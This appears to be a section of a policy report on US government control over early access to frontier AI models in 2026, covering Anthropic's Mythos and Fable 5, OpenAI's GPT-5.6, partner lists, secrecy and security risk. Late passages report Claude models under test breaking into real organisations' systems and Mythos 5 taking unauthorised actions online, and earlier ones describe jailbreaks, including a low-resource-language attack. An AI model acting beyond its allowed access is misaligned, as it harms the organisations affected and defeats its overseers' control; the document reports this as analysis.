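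At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government directing it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

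The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the concern was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The company objected that if the government recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic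 is not a neutral judge of this, but the government didn't publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the government's reasoning with Anthropic's.

The government may also have worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This concern would explain a ban on foreigners much better than a jailbreak would, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily.

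More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Google and Zoom, quickly asked the administration to lift the ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders did lose Mythos 5, but the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing's partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

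Some of Trump's allies thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks had a point, since a company that warns officials about its own model should expect that they might act on the warning.

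### Two approved lists on one day

On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Semafor reports that an annex to the letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to serve those institutions or their foreign employees, but the ban still applied to everyone else. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it.

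The government didn't say how it chose these institutions or whether Anthropic had proposed them. It wasn't even clear which companies they were, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to require licences again, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. A hospital or bank that built its security work around Mythos 5 could therefore lose access to it through no fault of its own.

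OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 the same day, giving its flagship version, Sol, to about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. News reports described a larger government role. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes officials approving access customer by customer.

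Both descriptions can be true, because a company that gives officials a list of names and waits for their answer has shared the names and sought approval. OpenAI disliked the arrangement and said that a process like this shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

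OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started, once the administration had approved. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI had evaluated the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. He called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them.

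The two lists had very different legal force. Anthropic would have violated an export order by serving a company outside its annex, while OpenAI would only have ignored a request. The practical difference was probably smaller, because OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. Officials approved the names on both lists before the new framework existed, so they had no finished threshold to measure either model against.

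The government lifted its export controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. During that time, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

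Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It isn't clear whether any of these promises was a condition for getting Fable 5 back. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that nobody had explained what Anthropic changed to address the Commerce Department's concern about foreigners.

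Mythos 5 stayed limited to a set of US organisations even after the controls ended. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. So the government kept its influence over the partner list after withdrawing the legal order that had given it that influence.

### Gold Eagle and two accounts of who decides

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse, a central office to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies and open-source groups. It collects reports of flaws, helps confirm them, decides which are most urgent and tries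 to stop several organisations from scanning the same software.

This could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing ran into. But within a week, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would instead create a central government body to decide which partners get new models, citing a person familiar with the matter (Quartz, 2026). Companies would need the government's approval before they brought any partner into a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI could then no longer choose partners the way they had for Glasswing and Daybreak.

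A White House official contradicted this, saying that the administration doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, that any work with laboratories is voluntary, and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The evidence better supports what the official says about Gold Eagle itself. The order assigns the clearinghouse work on flaws and patches, and covers partner selection in a separate section. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) includes praise for the programme from four senior officials but doesn't mention choosing who gets a model. CNBC's source may have confused Gold Eagle with the framework, or may have described a plan that the White House hadn't announced or later dropped.

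The official's broader claim is much harder to accept. About three weeks earlier, Lutnick had posted on X that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His letter of 26 June had an annex of permitted users, and a developer that needs a licence to serve anyone not listed there isn't deciding the scope of its own release. The official may have been describing the government's policy from July onwards, but the claim doesn't match what happened in June.

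### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but wouldn't say what was in it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies only the tests, not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

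On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also lists Google and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited learned about it from the news, if at all.

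Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who told Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) about the meetings:

- **Which models:** a covered model is closed (its developer doesn't publish the weights), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of such a risk.
- **Security:** models under review stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
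- **Reviewers:** officials from several parts of the administration take part, not a single office.
- **Timing:** the government encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

If this account is right, the framework oddly exempts developers that publish a dangerous model's weights, while reviewing those that keep an equally dangerous model behind a controlled service. Publishing the weights gives attackers the model at once. There are political and practical reasons for the exemption. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, attended the meetings, and the government couldn't make a Chinese developer like Z.ai take part anyway. Still, the exemption weakens any claim that the framework controls who gets dangerous abilities first.

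The request for nearly finished models addresses outside evaluators' complaint that they have to test unfinished versions, but it leaves little time to fix any serious problems they find.

Neither the order nor the reported contents explain how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Axios couldn't establish who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The question was still open in September, when The Information described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America (*Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*). Glasswing's criteria had also been vague, but companies that wanted to join at least knew to contact Anthropic.

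On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list of signatories, which included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted the standards, requirements, structure and details of how the process works.

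The letter's most specific complaint was about competition. The signatories argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source laboratories are at a disadvantage, and the large ones may end up shaping the rules for themselves. The claim about disadvantage seems right for any small company that is building a closed model and can't find out whether it will be covered. It is less convincing for open-source laboratories, since the framework reportedly exempts their models, but the government hadn't published that exemption, so the signatories could hardly rely on it.

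### Where the matter stood in December 2026

The latest firm evidence that the framework was still secret dates from 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He asks basic questions, such as which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

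How much say officials had over partner lists by December is uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were openly choosing their own defenders again, although Anthropic was reviewing applicants for its top tier jointly with the US government. This seems much closer to the White House official's account than what happened in June. However, a developer could also be clearing names with officials privately, and because the framework is unpublished, rejected applicants can't tell who made the decision.

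Congress may eventually settle this question. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits, security testing and more openness about the most advanced systems.

### The case for a government role

A government's best qualification for choosing partners is its access to classified intelligence, which developers lack, as IAPS pointed out. For example, if an intelligence agency learns that foreign hackers are inside the computers of three water companies, it can give those companies priority. It may also know that a respectable-looking applicant has ties to a hostile state. The government's worry about the South Korean company may or may not have been justified, but Anthropic probably couldn't have investigated it nearly as well as the government could.

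Officials are also accountable to the public in a way that a company's managers aren't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a role for private organisations in checking AI models, but only if the government approves those organisations and keeps the authority to act when they fail. The same reasoning applies to partner lists. If a partner leaks a dangerous model, people outside the company suffer most of the harm, so they should have some say, through their representatives, in who gets it.

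Anthropic agrees with part of this, even though it lost two models to the government's intervention. Its protest against the directive objected to how the government had acted in June. But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

The third argument is that the government has fewer commercial motives. It doesn't depend on a partner for computer chips, as Anthropic depends on Broadcom, or hope to sell the partner a subscription. It can favour organisations that would never be profitable customers. The executive order says agencies should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could meet Anthropic's 100-million-person benchmark.

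This third argument is weaker than it looks. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain financially if it cleared OpenAI's models faster than Anthropic's. The NSA has a different conflict because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. It could use 30 days alone with a new model to find flaws it would rather exploit than report. The order calls for limits on how agencies use a model, but those limits are part of the framework the public can't read.

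### The case against

Critics of the government's role worry first about favouritism. Anthropic received a ban with little explanation, while OpenAI received a request and was able to negotiate. One legitimate reason for the difference is that Fable 5 was already public when officials heard about the jailbreak, and GPT-5.6 wasn't. But the administration's allies had also been publicly blaming Anthropic's chief executive. When officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was fair or motivated by a grudge.

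Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether officials are competent to decide. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparation, had hired none of the experts it needed, and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals (PYMNTS repeated his remarks in June). Khan worked for a president of the other party, and he spoke before the framework was finished. CAISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 also suggests that some technical work supported that model's approval. His criticism fits the June directive better, since Anthropic says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

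Some of the secrecy is easy to justify, because an attacker could learn from the hacking tests. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping those tests classified but publishing a simpler screen based on a model's computing power or general abilities, which would tell developers whether they face a review without helping an attacker.

OpenAI objected mainly to the delay. The delays so far have been fairly short. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in restricted preview, and Mythos 5 was offline for two weeks. But defenders may have only a few months before attackers catch up, and they can't plan repairs around a model that might suddenly become unavailable. An unpredictable interruption can harm them more than a fixed wait of the same length, because they may decide not to rely on the model at all.

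Critics on both the left and the right object that "voluntary" is no longer an accurate description. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, calls the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion.

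They are probably right about June. OpenAI took part in a process it publicly opposed, and Anthropic kept clearing partners with the government after the controls had ended. But they can't show whether the pressure has lasted, because a company that submits a model today might do so out of fear or because it wants CAISI's help with testing. The best evidence would come from a developer that refused to take part. The order's text would support its refusal, but it couldn't be sure the Commerce Department wouldn't send another letter.

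## Who is left out, and what does it cost them?

Most of the world gets no early access, whether a developer or a government chooses who does. In 2026, being left out seems to have most harmed organisations that had the staff to use a model but weren't invited, such as European banks. The smallest organisations, such as rural water utilities, probably lost less, because they had few people to fix the problems the model would have found.

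### Three complaints

People who object to early access tend to treat three complaints as one: that those left out are easier to attack, that they lose business, and that nobody asked them how the model should behave. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a rural hospital doesn't compete with Apple, but criminals can still attack it and shut it down.

| Complaint | Who might make it | Evidence it needs |
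|---|---|---|
| Unequal protection | A water utility | Attackers succeed more often against outsiders than against similar organisations with access |
| Unequal commercial opportunity | A small security firm | It loses customers to a similar firm with access |
| Unequal influence | Speakers of a minority language | The finished model has faults that testers from their group would have caught |

In April 2026, Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have Claude Mythos, both to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026).

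The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU watchdog, warned in July that cyberattacks could set off runs on companies or countries that people think are less secure, Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. A bank could then lose customers because it was known to lack the best defences, even if nobody had attacked it.

The evidence for unequal protection is still weak. Mosk found that firms with early access disclosed many more flaws, but attackers exploited about as many as before. The commercial complaint rests mostly on arguments like Singh's about small security firms, not on sales figures. The evidence of unequal influence is better, at least for language.

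### Countries outside the United States

All eleven of Project Glasswing's named launch partners were American. European finance ministers and the European Central Bank (ECB) demanded access after learning that the Mythos model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web. As the finance ministers prepared to discuss the model, a senior EU official said governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do (The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*).

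India was in a similar position. Its central bank was considering direct talks with Anthropic, and the National Payments Corporation of India wanted to test the model with a few banks before any wider release, as Retail Banker International reported.

Anthropic told European officials privately that access would come "soon", according to The Next Web. The company may not have been free to promise more, because the White House was reportedly blocking it from adding users while the National Security Agency used the model.

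The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14, all friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. Anthropic didn't name the new participants, so it isn't clear whether India's payments body was one of them.

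ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had the best-documented wait. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing, and news reports soon counted it as a member. But according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on how to keep the model secure.

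Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the US export order of 12 June cut off ENISA, which had probably not started using the model. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The order also affected American companies' staff abroad. JPMorgan Chase stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's models, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

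ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, and only for defensive use. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test Mythos 5.

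OpenAI was much quicker. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This may be partly because the EU had already worked out security arrangements during its talks with Anthropic.

European politicians had also been pressing for access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get it. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Commission hasn't said whether any of this pressure worked.

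Euro-zone banks were also still excluded from Mythos on 7 July, according to Canepa, when the ECB told them to submit plans by the end of October for countering AI-enabled attacks. They had to start planning against a kind of model that they couldn't try on their own systems. By contrast, Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start, according to Cyprus Mail's source. Since 6 October, banks have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program without an invitation.

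The earlier worked example roughly shows how much such delays can harm a software vendor. Suppose attackers got a comparable model around 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began, when the Chinese company Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

| Vendor gets access | Users protected by 28 August if a fix takes 30 days | If a fix takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 93% | 63% |
| 2 June | 73% | 0% |
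| September | 0% | 0% |

These figures overstate the loss to a vendor without Mythos, which could still find some flaws with a public model. They also don't apply to ENISA, which doesn't sell software. ENISA mainly lost the chance to judge the danger for itself while the danger was new. By the time it got Mythos 5, anyone could probably download a model nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

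### Does exclusion push countries towards China?

Two days after the export order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. If Washington can switch off a model overnight, other countries have a reason to build their own or use Chinese models that anyone can download. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the order undermined the administration's own programme for exporting American AI.

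*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives examples of countries already looking elsewhere. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei markets DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to customers in Africa and Latin America. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

Much of this movement began before the order, although the order may have sped it up. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, two months before Glasswing existed. The EU launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology in early June, about a week before Anthropic shut its models off. A more relevant example is BNP Paribas, a French bank that expanded its work with the French developer Mistral while European banks were waiting for Mythos, according to Heise's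 *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He doubted that this would worry the US government much, because no other country, including China, comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips.

 

Countries therefore seem more likely to add a second supplier than to give up American models. But no government can order a developer to switch off a model that a country has downloaded, a protection Anthropic can't offer.

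### Small organisations

Community bankers worried about attacks from Mythos-like models while large banks got early access, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. They welcomed the June executive order's clause on helping small organisations get AI security tools. The clause gives the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 30 days to issue guidance, but it doesn't guarantee anyone access to a model.

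CISA has fewer people than it used to, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the government cut the agency's resources over the previous year, although water and gas suppliers could gain a lot from Mythos.

The American Public Power Association, the trade group for local power utilities, made them a more concrete offer. It uses money from the Department of Energy to assess their security and rate it gold, platinum or diamond, according to S&P Global (2026). The assessment helps a utility find gaps in its security, but someone still has to fix them.

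Many small organisations don't have anyone who can fix the flaws a new model finds. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of small water systems said they had limited ability to put security controls in place (AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025)). Microsoft's *Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) found that rural hospitals struggle to recruit IT specialists and often can't afford important protections. Experts told Axios that even with Mythos, state and local governments probably couldn't fix everything it found (*AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026)).

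These sources describe shortages of staff and money, but they don't measure how a small hospital would do if it got a model. A good model might save the hospital's only IT worker a lot of time.

High prices and changing access rules make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the best American models consistently. But experts also told Axios (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026) that these companies can defend themselves without those models. Attacks on US water systems in July 2026 support this. The attackers used control equipment exposed to the internet, weak or reused passwords, and undocumented remote connections, according to LevelBlue's *Practical Cybersecurity for Small Water Utilities*. LevelBlue sells security services, but a utility can change a weak password without Mythos.

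### Volunteer maintainers

People who maintain open-source software got more help than most small organisations. Anthropic gave money to open-source security groups, set aside credits for organisations that help maintainers, and later offered a free scanner. It also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports.

For most maintainers, though, early access meant somebody else used the model on their code and sent them the results. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 of the flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By 2 November, the share fixed had risen to 12%, but the number of reported flaws had more than tripled.

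Much of the checking also fell to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) says it sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside firm checking those reports first. Some maintainers had asked for this.

Claude's ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding which flaws to fix first. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would have treated at least 40% of these flaws as more urgent than they were.

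Other maintainers aren't told about the flaws in their code. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but only 1,862 of the flaws they checked had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic probably still knows about many flaws that the maintainers don't. Sending all of them at once would overwhelm the maintainers, so Anthropic can't easily solve this without paying for more people to write repairs.

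### Whose faults go unnoticed

GPT-4's outside testers leaned towards Western, English-speaking professionals. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach tested the released model with 520 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of them in English. When the researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of the four languages.

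A few Zulu speakers among the testers might well have found this gap before release. It also endangered people who speak only English, because an attacker with a translation tool doesn't need to know Zulu. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure is better evidence of what its testers missed than of how models behave now.

People with disabilities notice different faults from other testers. In a 2023 study by Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 people with various disabilities questioned a chatbot in 19 focus groups. They seldom found its answers openly offensive, but more often recognised subtle stereotypes, such as treating a disabled person's ordinary life as an inspiration to others. A tester looking only for insults would probably have passed those answers. Similarly, OpenAI learned from blind users of Be My Eyes how much they wanted descriptions of faces.

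There is less evidence about the effects of leaving out particular occupations. Almost none of DALL·E 2's first testers were creatives, but that doesn't show which faults creatives would have found. Being included as a tester doesn't guarantee influence either, as the Sora protest showed.

### Do large vendors' fixes protect everyone?

Anthropic answers the complaint about protection by saying that outsiders benefit even without the model. In May it wrote that when its partners fix their own code, they reduce the risk for every organisation that relies on that code, and so for billions of people.

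One of its examples is wolfSSL, open-source security software used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, so people whose devices have the new version are safer, even if they have never heard of Mythos.

This argument is even stronger for water utilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* counted 713 official warnings since 2010 about control equipment in the water sector. More than half concerned products from Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and ABB. Giving Mythos to those four companies would probably do more good than giving it to thousands of utilities that have nobody to run it.

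Wider access could also make outsiders less safe. Each poorly protected organisation with a login gives attackers another chance to steal one. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos. A small town might therefore be better off if it and ten thousand towns like it all went without the model.

This is a good argument for starting with vendors, but Anthropic didn't start with the ones that water utilities needed. Corman (2026) told Congress on 21 May that Glasswing included no makers of industrial control systems. Anthropic added organisations in power and water less than two weeks later.

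### Software that no partner maintains

Fixes from large vendors don't reach software those vendors didn't write, such as a payment program a bank's own staff wrote decades ago or a town's billing system from a contractor who has since retired. India's payments body wanted to use Mythos to examine its own systems and those of its banks, which an American partner would have little reason or permission to search.

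A vendor's fix can hurt people who don't install it, because attackers can work backwards from the patch to find the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that the release of a patch doesn't mean many people have installed it.

The worry about helping attackers doesn't justify every exclusion either. It is a strong reason not to give Mythos to anyone who asks, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a central bank or ENISA. The argument has also been somewhat weaker since August, because attackers can now download GLM-5.3.

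A large bank or payments company with its own code and engineers therefore had the most to gain from an invitation. The town with the old billing system needs someone to do the work for it. Since October, Anthropic has let approved security firms use its models on behalf of clients, which could help the town if it can afford to hire one.

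## What security risks do early partners bring?

Every organisation that can use a restricted model gives attackers another possible way in. A longer partner list is therefore riskier, but its length probably matters less than the security of the weakest partners and of the developer's own suppliers. The best-documented leak of a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, seems to have come through one of Anthropic's suppliers rather than a partner in Project Glasswing.

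### How access gets out

Most partners reach a model through a login, which a criminal can steal or an employee can lend to an unvetted colleague. A dishonest employee is harder to notice, because their requests come from an approved account and may look much like their normal work. Partners also have contractors the developer may know nothing about. Anthropic lets an organisation enrol at most 25 people in the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, but 200 organisations could together enrol 5,000.

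A partner can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it requires only an account and a very large number of questions. A developer can look for accounts that ask unusually many questions, but this can also flag defenders who are scanning a large body of code.

Partners could leak confidential information without leaking the model itself. They may learn about release dates, prices and abilities that the developer hasn't announced, and Glasswing's partners share some of their findings with one another. A list of unrepaired flaws could be more useful to an attacker than a week of access to the model that found them.

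A breach does much more damage if the attacker gets the model's weights, which the developer can't get back, than if they get a login, which the developer can shut off. Cloud companies that host a model carry the larger risk because the weights have to be on their machines.

Governments might also bring security risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as giving the federal government a "pre-release copy" of a frontier model, but the order's word is "access", which could equally mean a login.

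### How the risk grows with the number of partners

If each partner has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* partners has a breach that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200 partners, roughly the total Bloomberg reported after Glasswing's expansion in June 2026.

A head start may last less than a year, which reduces the risk. Glasswing had about 50 partners for eight weeks, then about 200 for the twelve weeks until Z.ai was due to publish the weights of its rival model GLM-5.3. If each partner had a 1% chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach over those 20 weeks was about 42%. It would have been about 18% if Anthropic had kept to the first 50 partners.

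In practice, though, a bank with a large security team and a charity with none wouldn't both have a 1% chance. The last three rows of this table show what happens if ten of the 200 partners have much weaker security than the rest. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

| Partners | Yearly chance of a breach | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% each | 39% |
| 200 | 1% each | 87% |
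| 200 | 0.5% for 190 of them, 10% for the other ten | 87% |
| 190, after removing the ten weak ones | 0.5% each | 61% |
| 190, after removing ten strong ones | 0.5% for 180 of them, 10% for the other ten | 86% |

Turning away ten partners with strong security barely reduces the risk of a leak. Developers should therefore focus on finding partners with weak security, or on helping them improve it, before limiting the number of partners.

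The chances aren't independent either, because partners can share suppliers, which makes breaches rarer but much larger. Suppose all 200 partners log in through the same identity service, and the only way in is a breach of that service, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The yearly chance of any breach falls from 87% to 1%, but a breach exposes all 200 partners at once.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models under test broke into real organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. If Anthropic had five equally risky partners and the incidents were unrelated, the chance of all four involving the same partner would be less than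 1%.

These cases involved no theft, but they point to a risk that evaluators bring and ordinary customers mostly don't. Evaluators often need a model without its usual safeguards, so a mistake in their setup can do more harm. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

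### The Mythos leak of April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group didn't use the model for cybersecurity work is weaker because it relies on the person's word.

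Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. According to Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*, the activity appeared to involve an outside development platform, not the service that customers use. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic hasn't reported its findings.

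Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. So weaknesses at two companies together let the group in, and the leak could have happened even if Anthropic had admitted no partners. The calculation above would have missed both weaknesses because it counts only early-access partners.

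In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public in protest, and OpenAI suspended every early tester. An identity check wouldn't have stopped the artists, because OpenAI had invited them to test the model.

### What the protections can do

Identity checks keep out impostors and invented companies, but they do much less to stop a dishonest employee at a real company. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its defenders' programme, acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

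Contracts govern how partners use a model after they are approved. Under OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, a customer may give access only to staff who need it, and can't share logins with outsiders or resell the model's abilities without written consent. The customer is responsible for everything done under its logins and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. These terms don't prevent theft, but a customer that reports a stolen login the same day gives OpenAI a chance to block the thief's access.

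OpenAI also limits what some partners may do with the model. Those approved for government work can use it only for that work, not for their own corporate security or product development. A narrow purpose makes misuse easier to spot, because any other activity on the account stands out.

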